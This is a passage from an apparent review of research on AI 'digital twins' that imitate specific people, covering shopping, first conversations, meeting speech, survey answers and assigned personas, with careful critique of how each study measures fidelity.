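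Their dataset contains 5,274 sessions from 5,222 people. With about one session per person, researchers can use it to test whether a copy resembles someone's behaviour on one occasion, but not whether the copy has learned that person's habits. They could test for habits with Zhao and colleagues' data, since 5,768 of those shoppers have about ten sessions each.

### Forty shoppers and their twins

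Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, compared 40 people with their digital twins. Each person completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, such as finding a monitor for under $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. The twins repeated the tasks on the real website. Each twin was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted rather than trained to act like the person, with a profile based on surveys and the person's behaviour in the study.

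Every participant bought something, and the twins did so in 76 of 80 sessions. Twins and people agreed well on whether to buy, with an F1 of 0.9, but a program that always bought would have had a perfect F1. The score therefore shows almost nothing about whether a twin can predict when its person would leave without buying.

The choice of product is more informative, and a twin picked the same product as its person in only 1.3% of cases, or one session in 80. The twins' choices were also more alike than the people's, with duplicates making up 45% of the twins' selections and 23% of the participants'.

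Their paths differed too, although their conversations had about the same number of turns (2.1 for twins and 1.9 for people). Twins clicked on more recommended products per session (1.9, compared with 1.2 for people) and asked Rufus's suggested follow-up questions six times as often. Sun and colleagues compared the sequences of actions using Levenshtein distance, counting changed actions instead of changed characters. The average similarity was 0.11, where 1 means identical. Two people doing the same task might also take very different paths, so the figure needs a baseline. Comparing each twin with the other participants who had the same task would show whether it resembles its own person more than it resembles them.

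## Copying how a person talks and how they judge

Shopping sessions record what people choose but very little of how they talk, while conversations often leave out what people think of each other. A model that copies how someone talks in conversation can therefore sound like them without judging others as they would, and detecting this requires measuring judgment separately. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* does this by having twins hold first conversations on their owners' behalf and then rate how much they liked the other person.

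### Rehearsing a first meeting

The study uses CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 unscripted video calls between strangers. Each call lasted at least 25 minutes, and afterwards both people rated how much they liked their partner from 1 to 7. The researchers reserved 355 calls for testing, chosen so that each of the 710 people in them appears only once. They built each person's twin only from that person's other calls.

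A twin is an open model with 27 billion parameters and a prompt containing a "persona card". The card lists the owner's age, sex, education and self-rated personality traits, and includes three excerpts of about 400 words from the owner's other calls. The twins of two people who really met then talk to each other, and each sees only its own card. After this rehearsal, each twin answers the same question about liking. The researchers don't take the most probable answer but average over all seven ratings, where $p(k)$ is the probability the model gives to rating $k$:

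$$\text{predicted liking}=\sum_{k=1}^{7}k\,p(k)$$

They run four rehearsals per pair, average both twins' predictions, and compare the result with the average of the two people's real ratings. They measure agreement with Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 if the predictions put the pairs in the right order and around 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the real one. Spearman's $\rho$ ignores errors that affect every pair equally, which matters because twins give average ratings of about 4.4 where people give 6.0.

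With no further personalisation, the twins reached a $\rho$ of 0.277 in the better of two rounds. A simple statistical model did slightly worse (0.242) with only the two people's questionnaires and better (0.330) when it also had their ratings from other calls. The language model scored 0.321 when it read a transcript of the real call, so the rehearsals kept most of the real conversation's predictive value for the model.

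Most of this signal doesn't depend on whose rating the model is supposed to give. Most of the correlation remained when the researchers gave the model somebody else's persona card for the rating step, but it disappeared (−0.038) when they swapped in another pair's rehearsal. The model's ratings seem to reflect whether a conversation is going well, which any reader might notice.

### Making the twins sound like their owners

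The researchers tried two ways to make a twin talk more like its owner. One was an adapter trained on people's own turns in the excerpts. Everyone shared this adapter, unlike the separate adapters for annotators. The other was activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state as it generates text. Each person had their own vector, which combined a part fitted to their excerpts with a part computed from their personality scores. Switching each method on or off gave four kinds of twin.

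In round 1, the researchers chose the test pairs, the four kinds of twin and the main comparison (twins with both methods against twins with neither) before looking at any outcomes. Conversations ran for 40 turns. In round 2, they retrained the steering vectors, let conversations run to about 1,300 words and had the unmodified base model give all the ratings. Brackets below show 95% intervals.

| Twin | ρ, round 1 | ρ, round 2 | Difference from base, round 2 | Calls with a repeated sentence, round 2 |
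|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 0.231 | 0.277 | | 6% |
| shared adapter | 0.206 | 0.129 | −0.148 [−0.263, −0.030] | 74% |
| personal steering | 0.133 | 0.004 | −0.273 [−0.398, −0.142] | 38% |
| both | 0.154 | 0.094 | −0.183 [−0.294, −0.066] | 69% |

In round 1, the fully personalised twins scored 0.077 lower than the base twins, with an interval from 0.192 lower to 0.039 higher. That makes a gain of more than about 0.04 unlikely, but it doesn't establish that personalisation did harm. In round 2 the deficit grew to 0.183, with an interval from 0.066 to 0.294, which excludes zero. Round 2 was exploratory because the researchers had already seen the outcomes and did not correct for making many comparisons. But most of their changes were meant to repair the personalised twins, so they seem unlikely to have biased the result against them.

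### What broke

Twins with the adapter repeated a whole sentence of four or more words in about 70% of calls, while real CANDOR speakers never did. A repetitive conversation contains less information about whether two people would get on, which probably explains part of the loss. It can't explain all of it, because the twins with steering alone repeated themselves about half as often but predicted worst of all. Their problem may have been long turns, with a median of 18 words compared with 4 in real calls.

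The part of the round 1 steering vectors that differed between people held only 0.4% of the vector's energy (a measure of its size), so steering pushed the model in the same direction for nearly everyone. Retraining fixed this, but two other faults remained. Steering a personality trait upwards slightly lowered the model's score for that trait on a questionnaire. The model also predicted a person's held-out speech no better with that person's vector than with no vector, although it did worse than both with another person's vector. The retrained vectors therefore contain some information about the individual, but apparently only enough to make up for the damage that steering does.

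Another fault in round 1 was that the adapter stayed on when the twins rated their conversations, so training meant to change how they talked also changed how they judged. Ratings from repeated rehearsals of the same pair agreed at about 0.1 with the adapter and 0.51 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With the adapter on during rating, even a perfect imitation of the owner's speech could have scored badly. When the base model reread the same conversations, agreement improved but did not fully recover, so the adapter had harmed the conversations as well.

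These faults limit what the experiment shows about personalisation. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* acknowledges that it tested two ways of changing style, not likeness to the owner itself. A fair test would need twins that are recognisably like their owners and can still hold a normal conversation. The experiment does show that these two methods made the predictions worse, and that style training can damage the conversation that a judgment depends on.

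There is a better argument that even perfect imitation of how both people talked would probably have added little for this model and this question. The transcripts of the real calls record how the owners actually talked, and the model's predictions from them reached only 0.321, which is 0.044 above the base twins, with an interval from −0.051 to 0.142.

### Whose judgment is it?

Averaging the two ratings in a pair hides whether each twin judged like the person it copies. The two people in a call often disagreed about how much they liked each other, and their ratings correlated at only 0.245. To isolate judgment, the researchers gave the model transcripts of the real calls. The ratings it gave on each person's behalf correlated with that person's own ratings at 0.23 to 0.24, about 0.08 [0.01, 0.15] higher than with the partner's ratings. The model correctly picked which of the two liked the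 other more in 53% to 54% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Telling the model how its owner usually rates people corrected the overall level of its ratings. The average rose from 4.47 to 5.71, and the average error nearly halved. But the correlation with the owner's individual ratings hardly improved, rising by 0.04 [−0.05, 0.14] to 0.284. It fell to 0.005 when the prompt contained another person's history. The model was largely repeating the number it had been given instead of weighing it against the conversation.

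A plain statistical formula used the history better. The researchers fitted it to 574 other real calls, combining the owner's questionnaire and past ratings with the twin's answers to seven questions, such as whether it had felt liked. Including the twin's answers raised the correlation with individual ratings from 0.204 to 0.260. This gain of 0.056 narrowly misses the usual standard of evidence because its interval, −0.001 to 0.111, includes zero. On the rehearsals, the formula predicted the pairs' average liking better than questionnaires and history alone.

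Even this formula mostly captures how people in general turn impressions into ratings. Each test person had only one to three past ratings, which may show whether someone rates generously but not what they like in other people. The formula correctly identified who liked the other more in about 61% of pairs, with or without the twin's answers.

In the researchers' pilot on negotiations, by contrast, the simulated talk was the weaker part. The model had to predict how much the two sides liked each other afterwards. It scored 0.523 from transcripts of real negotiations and 0.159 from negotiations between twins. Comparing predictions from real and simulated conversations shows whether a twin needs better conversation or better judgment.

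### Plausible speakers and identifiable speakers

*Point of Order* measured how well models copy the way a person talks, using public Zoom recordings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. Its researchers identified each speaker from the name on the highlighted video tile. They fine-tuned three large models on the transcripts, adding action tags that label what each turn does, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification. The models then played the speakers in simulated meetings.

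The *fool rate* uses a separate classifier for each speaker to predict whether an utterance could be that speaker's. *Speaker attribution* uses a single classifier that chooses among the six to eight speakers in that forum. Besides the rise in the fool rate already mentioned (0.325 to 0.639), fine-tuning with tags raised attribution from 0.212 to 0.446, compared with prompting the same models with tags. These figures come from the paper's detailed breakdown. Its main results give lower attribution scores, averaging about 0.15 before fine-tuning and 0.28 after.

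It is easier to make a copy plausible than identifiable, because the same remark can be plausible for several people. Suppose three board members often ask about the budget. All three of their yes-or-no classifiers may accept a simulated question about the budget, but the attribution classifier can assign it to only one of them. To be identifiable, a copy has to reproduce what distinguishes its target from colleagues who discuss the same agenda in the same official language.

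The classifiers often misidentify real speakers. By a rough calculation from their published precision and recall, the yes-or-no classifiers accept about 87% of a speaker's own utterances and 28% of other people's. One judge's classifier accepts more than half of what other people say in court. The prompted models' fool rate of 0.325 is therefore barely higher than colleagues would get without trying to imitate anyone. On real speech, the attribution classifier names the right person only about 56% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

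In the detailed figures, fine-tuning brought the copies about 61% of the way from other people's speech to the speaker's own on the fool rate, and about 72% of the way from guessing to real speech on attribution. In the main figures, the corresponding shares were about 50% and 30%. Identity therefore lags behind plausibility in the main figures but not in the detailed ones. Some of the gap between 0.639 and 0.446 arises because the attribution test is harder for everyone, including the real speakers.

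The fine-tuned models became more recognisable when the researchers removed the prompt's numerical summary of the speaker's habits, such as how often they ask questions. The fool rate rose to 0.89 and attribution to 0.61. Both are slightly above the scores of real speech, which would suggest the models were exaggerating if the difference is more than noise.

Fine-tuning made the simulated speakers sound more like the real people, but it did not make their votes more consistent with what they had said in the discussion. With action tags, it lowered this consistency in all three models, from an average of 0.83 to 0.68. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because the prompted models seldom reached a vote. A simulated member can also vote consistently and still vote differently from the real one, so consistency doesn't measure decision accuracy.

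### When the judges know the person

Friends and relatives know things about a person that no transcript contains. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) made AI copies of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew them. Each participant chatted by text for three minutes with either the person or a copy, then rated the partner on a scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human". Some of the set topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, called for style, while others, such as a favourite vacation, called for personal knowledge.

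The most successful copy was a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the person's messages and connected to a memory system that summarised years of conversations. Participants took it for the person in 44.44% of chats. The best model without fine-tuning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same memory system and a sample of the person's chats, was taken for the person in 25.00%. The real people were recognised as themselves in 70.53% of chats and mistaken for an AI by their own acquaintances in the rest, so the copy's score should be compared with 70.53% rather than 100%.

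The test is more lenient than it sounds because Shi and colleagues did not include other people as impostors. Participants knew that their partner was either the person or an AI, so a copy could pass by seeming human, even if it didn't seem like that person.

Memory also seemed to involve a trade-off. On a seven-point scale, it raised the fine-tuned model's ratings on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17 but lowered them on style topics from 3.48 to 3.19. Neither change is much larger than its uncertainty, though the gain on personal topics is more convincing. Shi and colleagues noticed that models sometimes inserted remembered details where they didn't belong.

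*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer division between style and opinion. The researchers built several copies of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Seven acquaintances and five strangers ranked the copies' answers to 60 questions alongside the volunteer's own. The strangers ranked answers from a model with memory but no fine-tuning above the volunteer's. The acquaintances most often put the volunteer's answers first and ranked the copies without fine-tuning lowest.

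Fine-tuning helped mainly with small talk, and looking up old messages helped mainly with opinions. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer chose big ones for the people and the exposure. The copy with only fine-tuning said the question was tough and both were appealing, then asked what the other person thought. That reply reads like a natural text message but leaves out the volunteer's opinion. A copy with both fine-tuning and memory replied that small cities were too slow, and acquaintances ranked this copy best of the five.

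*Who are you?* made the identification harder by letting friends of its lead author chat with him and his copy at the same time. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, the copy competed with a human friend pretending to be him, and it won 7. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing. Even without any AI, players identified their real friend in only 17 of 30 earlier rounds.

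The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores. Friends complained that the copy used too many emojis and repeated the same greeting three times, which are signs that it exaggerated the author's habits. They also found some of his usual behaviour missing. One had called him incompetent and expected him to push back, but the copy let it go. Another said he would have been more proactive. The copy's prompt told it to stay on topic, which may have discouraged arguments, so the missing disagreement could come from the instructions rather than from what the model learned about him.

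### Learning the words without the opinion

If fine-tuning mainly teaches style, a model could sound like a person while arguing against that person's views. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this in *HumanLM*, where they fine-tuned models to reproduce about 216,000 comments, reviews, emails and chat messages from 26,000 people. The models matched people's tone well but frequently took the opposite position. A language-model judge scored how closely each response matched the real one in stance, emotion and similar respects. Scores averaged 6.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 9.5% for the same model without any additional training.

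This is partly because the training loss rewards exact words. A person who disagrees with a plan might write "bad idea" or "not a good start", and a model that predicts the wrong one is penalised even though both express the same opinion. As with annotators' labels, the opinion may also depend on only a few of the words in a response.

Wu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model both for its response and for correctly describing attributes of the person such as stance, beliefs and emotions. This raised the average score to 13.2%, which is still low. Like the score, the training reward came from a language-model judge, although a different one, so the training resembled the test. A study with 111 people provides better evidence. Each person wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. They rated the new method's response most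 similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The study did not include the fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning can preserve a person's opinions. *DEBATE* (2025) recorded group discussions on 107 topics and fine-tuned three small models on them, which brought the simulated participants' stances closer to those of the real ones. Discussions may be an easier case, because people state their position repeatedly and the model can pick it up from their earlier messages. Participants also rated their own beliefs privately, and these ratings showed that the simulated participants still did not change their minds in the same way as the people they were copying.

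## Copying survey and experiment participants

People in surveys and experiments give their judgments directly, as a number on a scale or a choice between options. These answers show almost no personal style, so a copy can resemble its target person only through the answers themselves. Scores for the copies can still conflict, because a set of copies might come close to each person's answers without showing how the people differ.

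### Building a twin from a questionnaire

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on topics including demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. To build a person's twin, they put that person's answers, as text, in a language model's prompt. The model then answered 88 questions that the prompt left out, which came from 16 well-known experiments on biases and a study of whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. About two weeks after the last of three survey rounds, the participants answered the same 88 questions again.

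On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. On a numerical question, near misses earn partial credit:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{|\text{twin's answer}-\text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 4, the accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. The twins averaged 71.72%, compared with 59.17% for random guessing. Other models and prompt formats gave between 68% and 72%. Preliminary fine-tuning reached 69.61%, slightly below the plain prompt.

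Many of the twins' errors came from answering better than the people they were meant to copy. In one task, about 30% of people chose the best strategy for predicting random events, whereas every twin did. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54, while people's guesses moved towards a misleading number mentioned beforehand.

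### Error, order and spread

Suppose five people rate how likely they are to buy a product, from 0 to 100, and four sets of twins are used to reproduce their answers. Correlation is 1 if the twins' answers rise in a straight line with the people's, and −1 if they fall in a straight line as the people's rise. Spread is the standard deviation.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Accuracy | Correlation | Spread |
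|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | | | 14.1 |
| Twins, all the same | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 88.0% | undefined | 0 |
| Twins, reversed order | 52 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 86.8% | −1 | 1.4 |
| Twins, right order but narrow | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 89.2% | 1 | 1.4 |
| Twins, right order but too high | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80.0% | 1 | 14.1 |

The reversed twins rank all five people backwards, but their accuracy is only 2.4 points below that of the narrow twins, which rank everyone correctly. Both sets get their accuracy mostly from keeping their answers close to 50. The last set of twins has the right order and spread but the lowest accuracy, because every answer is 20 points too high.

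Which failure matters depends on the use. A shop that wants to send a discount to its keenest customers only needs the twins to rank customers correctly. If it wants to know how many people would rate the product 60 or higher, the twins with a narrow range of ratings are useless, because none of them gives a rating that high.

Narrow answers also have an advantage. Say the twins get the average right, the people's spread is $\sigma$, the twins' spread is $s$ and the correlation is $r$. The mean squared error is then

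$$\sigma^2+s^2-2r\sigma s$$

Stretching the twins' answers away from the average changes $s$ but not $r$. The error is lowest when $s=r\sigma$, so twins with a correlation of 0.2 are most accurate with a fifth of the people's spread. Their error is then $0.96\sigma^2$. Giving them the full human spread raises it to $1.6\sigma^2$, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone ($\sigma^2$). This is the same conflict as with the person who says yes 70% of the time, but for numerical answers, and it again disappears when the model can predict the person perfectly. For any positive correlation, matching the human spread multiplies the lowest error by $2/(1+r)$, which is less than 2.

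### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, invited people from the same panel to 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, hidden fees and the sharing of news headlines. GPT-4.1 answered as each participant's twin. It also answered with only 14 demographic facts about the person and with no personal information. The table averages the results over as many as 164 outcomes.

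| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| the person's earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| demographics only | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Hundreds of earlier answers improved accuracy by 0.2 points over demographics and by 1.4 points over no personal data. They did more for correlation, which measures whether the twins reproduce differences between people. A correlation of 0.197 is still low, since it corresponds to about 4% of the variation in people's answers. (The model without personal data has a correlation above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions, and its answers changed with the version.)

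A large gain in correlation can come with only a small gain in accuracy. For a rating of how little control people felt they had, using the full set of answers instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues treat this as a distortion and propose equal spread as a benchmark for progress. That makes sense if the twins are meant to stand in for a population. But at a correlation of about 0.2, the formula above implies that the most accurate twins would vary much less than people do. Widening the spread without improving the correlation would make the twins less accurate copies of individuals.

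Peng and colleagues also found that a full twin's answers were closer to those of the model without personal data (an average difference of 17.5% of the scale) than to the real person's (25.2%). They conclude that the underlying model still dominates the twin. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a person's answers include random variation that no twin could predict, while both sets of simulated answers come from the same model. The result is still consistent with the tiny gain in accuracy.

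Some of the shortfall comes from the personal data, because the questionnaires seem to contain only limited information about how people will answer the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model separately for each outcome, using the same personal data and up to 650 participants' real answers to the question being predicted. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, roughly matched the statistical model's correlation when it was trained on 180 participants' answers, and its accuracy when it was trained on 75.

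Newer base models did not significantly improve on GPT-4.1, and neither did fine-tuning it on Twin-2K-500. Making the model's token choices less random helped a little, raising the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 75.2%.

The twins sometimes reproduced published findings instead of the participants' responses. In a famous experiment on organ donation, more people agreed to donate when donating was the default. The twins showed a strong default effect on this question, but the participants in the new study showed none. On a less familiar question about green energy plans, the default influenced the participants but not the twins. A twin tested only on famous experiments could therefore look accurate because the results were in the model's training data.

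Matching a population's average is also poor evidence that the individual twins are accurate. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, in a European social survey, recovery of individual answers was negligible and was not associated with recovery of the overall results.

### What people's inconsistency does to the score

When the Twin-2K-500 participants answered the held-out questions a second time, their new answers predicted their old ones with 81.72% accuracy. It would be unreasonable to expect 100% from a twin when the person can't achieve it, so researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's self-consistency. This adjustment raises these twins' accuracy from 71.72% to about 88%.

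The division makes a weak predictor look strong as well. Random guessing, at 59.17%, becomes 72%. A fairer calculation sets guessing at 0 and self-consistency at 1:

$$\frac{71.72-59.17}{81.72-59.17}\approx 0.56$$

By this measure the twins cover 56% of the distance, which is the same sort of rescaling that ImiScore applies to recognisability.

The choice of baseline matters even more in the mega-study. Its participants did not answer the new questions twice, so the figures below are rough estimates that use the 81.7% from the earlier questions.

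| Calculation | Full twins | Same model, no personal data |
|---|---|---|
| raw accuracy | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| divided by self-consistency | 92% | 90% |
| share of the distance from random guessing | 63% | 56% |
| share of the distance from the model with no personal data | 17% | 0% |

Reporting 92% would be arithmetically correct, but a model that knows nothing about the person would get 90%. The last row is the most relevant to a claim about copying individuals. The same check is useful for other results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites twins built from interviews whose score on a general social survey, divided by self-consistency, was 0.83. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the interviews added 0.09.

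Self-consistency isn't a true ceiling either. For the person who says yes 70% of the time, a twin that always says yes matches more answers (70%) than the person's own second answer would (58%). Similarly, if a person's numerical answers vary randomly in a bell-shaped pattern around a stable value, a twin that always gives that value has an average miss $\sqrt 2$ times smaller than that of the person's own second answer. Across the whole dataset, that would reduce the participants' average miss of 18.3% to 12.9%, for an accuracy of about 87%. A twin could therefore score above 100% after the division without any mistake in the measurement.

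On the other hand, participants who remember their answers from two weeks earlier may repeat them, which makes their opinions look more consistent than they are.

### Fine-tuning on a few participants

Training might help more when the examples come from the same experiment as the test. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4.1 in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*. They gave the model each participant's demographics but no earlier answers, so they were testing whether the simulated group resembles the real one, which is easier than copying each individual.

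In the experiment, 929 Americans played robbers who could steal treasure from one of two beaches. The queen who owned it announced where she had put new security measures, but her announcement could be false. Participants estimated the chances that the security was at the first beach only, the second only or both. They then chose a beach to rob or gave up. The eight groups saw different announcements and different values for the treasure.

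Without training, the model produced only 19 different combinations of the three estimates in 929 simulations, compared with 340 for people. When it rated one beach as the most likely to have new security, it nearly always robbed that beach, whereas people did so 24.7% of the time.

Training on just 30 participants from one group made the model's estimates far more varied and at least halved their Jensen–Shannon distance from the real ones. It also made the odd robberies less than half as common. Training on a quarter of the participants from all eight groups brought the rate of odd robberies down to about 24%, almost exactly the human rate. That comparison slightly favors the model, because the simulations apparently included the people in the training data.

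Wang and colleagues then repeated the original study's six regressions on the simulated data. A regression coefficient estimates how one thing changes with another, such as how the choice of beach changes with a person's beliefs about security. The human data gave 22 coefficients, 13 of them statistically significant. Below, an effect counts as reproduced if it is significant and has the right sign, and as false if it is significant only in the simulation. "Balanced" samples were meant to have equal numbers from each ethnic group.

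| Training data | Different belief patterns | Effects reproduced | False effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| one group, random | 374 | 0 of 13 | 1 of 9 |
| one group, balanced | 244 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 9 |
| four groups, random | 291 | 9 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| four groups, balanced | 278 | 10 of 13 | 3 of 9 |
| all groups, random | 308 | 7 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| all groups, balanced | 338 | 9 of 13 | 6 of 9 |

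(The untrained model never gave up the robbery, so Wang and colleagues could not run two of the regressions on its data.)

One model trained on 30 people gave more varied answers than the humans and reproduced none of the 13 effects. Another produced 338 belief patterns, almost the same as the human count, but also six false effects. A model can therefore recover the variety in human answers without recovering the relationships between them. Shuffling the beliefs among the participants, for example, would not change the number of patterns, but a regression depends on which beliefs go with which announcements and choices.

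Reproducing 10 of 13 effects may be a better result than it seems, because a new sample of people would probably miss some too. An effect that was only just significant the first time has roughly an even chance of being significant again. Wang and colleagues don't report how well a second human sample would do. The best model's three false positives are harder to attribute to chance, because a new human sample should produce fewer than one on average if the nine effects really are absent.

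### Continuing a person's own decisions

The most direct way to show a model how someone behaves in a task is to give it that person's earlier decisions in the same task. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* did this in the auction mentioned earlier, where participants set a reserve price (the lowest bid they would accept) in each of 60 rounds, and in an inventory task, where participants ordered stock for 30 rounds without knowing the demand. In both tasks, GPT-4o received the first half of a person's decisions and generated the second half.

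The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance in this table compares the model's decisions with people's. For any value, the model and people each have a share of decisions at or below it, and the KS distance is the largest difference between those two shares. A distance of zero means the distributions are identical.

| Task | Decisions by | Average | Spread | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | people | 27.3 | 23.2 | |
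| | model, no guidance | 16.1 | 11.7 | 0.41 |
| | model told to seek risk | 81.6 | 15.0 | 0.84 |
| | model with the person's history | 27.1 | 21.9 | 0.05 |
| Inventory | people | 163.8 | 61.3 | |
| | model, no guidance | 158.4 | 20.6 | 0.30 |
| | model told to seek risk | 275.4 | 11.9 | 0.88 |
| | model with the person's history | 159.3 | 43.9 | 0.11 |

Personal histories closed most of the gap in the auction, where the copies' decisions had 94% of the human spread, but their inventory decisions had only 72%. Even in the auction, the copies' prices were less varied, with an entropy equivalent to about 25 equally common prices, compared with about 34 for people. Telling the model to seek risk made the match much worse, an early sign that a short description can exaggerate a character.

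In the auction, the risk-seeking model made a profit of only 5.8 per round, compared with 32.8 for people. The unguided model set much lower and less varied prices than people did, but this difference didn't show in its profit, which was 33.0. The copies with histories earned 33.5.

The copies also picked up people's habit of setting higher reserve prices when there were more bidders, although in theory the best reserve price in this auction doesn't depend on the number of bidders. The correlation between price and number of bidders was 0.42 for people and between 0.46 and 0.49 for the copies. The copies may have shown this pattern slightly more consistently than people did, but the difference is small.

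Shuffling or reversing the person's earlier rounds hardly changed the results. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* interprets this as a sign that the model extracts an underlying pattern rather than just continuing a sequence. However, the KS distance and the spread ignore the order of decisions, so they can't identify a copy that chose the right mixture of prices but in the wrong rounds. In one of the four examples shown, the person abruptly changed strategy and the copy did not follow. Comparing the copy's price with the person's in every round would show how often that happens.

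## Giving a model an assigned character

A developer can also give a model a character through a description, such as "a kindergartener who just learned their numbers". This character isn't a real person, so there are usually no recorded decisions to use in calculating decision accuracy, and no habits to count. Judges instead rate how well the output fits the description. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) lists six benchmarks that mostly measure this fit. It scores fit to the role separately from benefits such as better expert reasoning and from problems such as invented details.

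The missing record makes exaggeration harder to detect. When a model imitates a real annotator, an ImiScore above 1 is a warning. But the word "extraverted" doesn't specify how extraverted a character should be, so a more extreme performance can be mistaken for a more faithful one.

Characters from novels are an intermediate case, because the text records some of what they do. *ArcANE* (2026) trained models to play a character at a particular phase of the story, using preference pairs that contrast that phase with an adjacent one. But a character often behaves similarly in both phases, especially when the scene leaves little choice of action. In those cases, training the model to behave differently in each phase lowered fidelity. CAPO's pairs carry a similar risk when two annotators give nearly identical explanations.

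### Right answers and staying in character

An assigned character can change how well a model does a task, even when the character is unrelated to the task. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), openness and extraversion had the largest effects on task performance, about 12% each, compared with 4% for neuroticism.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied whether training on verifiable answers reduces this dependence. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model only if its final answer is correct. They measured steadiness with a stability score, the model's accuracy as its worst character divided by its accuracy as its best:

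$$\text{stability}=\frac{\min_p \text{accuracy}(p)}{\max_p \text{accuracy}(p)}$$

A model that solves 40% of problems as a carpenter and 50% as a mathematician, its worst and best characters, scores 0.8.

The first comparison used released models playing 16 characters. On MATH500, a set of difficult math problems, the Qwen3 models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 and the Llama models between 0.50 and 0.93. When a Qwen3 and a Llama model both played the kindergartener, a language-model judge rated Llama more childlike in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3 in 33.0%. This is weak evidence about the effect of training with verifiable rewards, because the two families differ in many other ways. Only the largest of the five Qwen3 models had received this training, while the others had learned from larger models' outputs.

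The controlled experiment is more informative. Every model in the table below started as Llama-3.1-8B and was trained on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems. The accuracy and stability figures are for MATH500. Consistency is a five-point score from PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark, for how well the model keeps its assigned identity when questioned.

| Training | Worst character | Best character | Average | Stability | Consistency |
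|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT on plain solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| the same, with characters in the prompts | 33.0% | 35.3% | 34.2% | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| SFT on solutions rewritten in character | 24.8% | 41.2% | 37.4% | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| verifiable reward | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| verifiable reward, with characters in the prompts | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

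(The stability scores differ slightly from the ratios of the first two columns, perhaps because of how they were averaged over repeated runs.)

The most stable model is also the least accurate. A model can score well on stability by performing equally badly whichever character it is assigned, so stability is a useful measure only alongside accuracy.

The verifiable reward on its own raised accuracy and stability but lowered consistency slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06. All the published PersonaGym scores are multiples of 1/32, as they would be if two judges each gave 16 characters a whole-number score. If so, consistency fell by a total of four points across 32 ratings. The reward lowered the score for the character's way of speaking by more, from 2.44 to 2.13, but raised the other three PersonaGym scores and, slightly, the overall average. Training on right answers seems to have weakened the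 character's voice and identity without making the model worse at role-playing in general.

PerMix-RLVR, the last row of the table, keeps the same reward but puts a random character in each training prompt. The 25 training characters include a poet, a conspiracy theorist and Harry Potter, and none of them appears in the test. This raised consistency to 3.41, more than recovering what was lost, and returned the score for speech to 2.44. It also raised accuracy by 7 points for the worst character and lowered it by 1 point for the best.

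Oh and colleagues explain the effect on accuracy by treating the reward as a filter on styles. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ is the initial probability of a style $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the chance of a correct answer in that style, the ideal trained model uses the style with probability

$$\pi^*(s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\left[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model playing a kindergartener uses a childlike style 80% of the time, with 10% of answers correct, and a textbook style 20% of the time, with 50% correct. With $\beta=0.5$, training raises its accuracy from 18% to 62% and reduces the childlike style to 61%. The reward never mentions style, but it still favours the style that produces more right answers.

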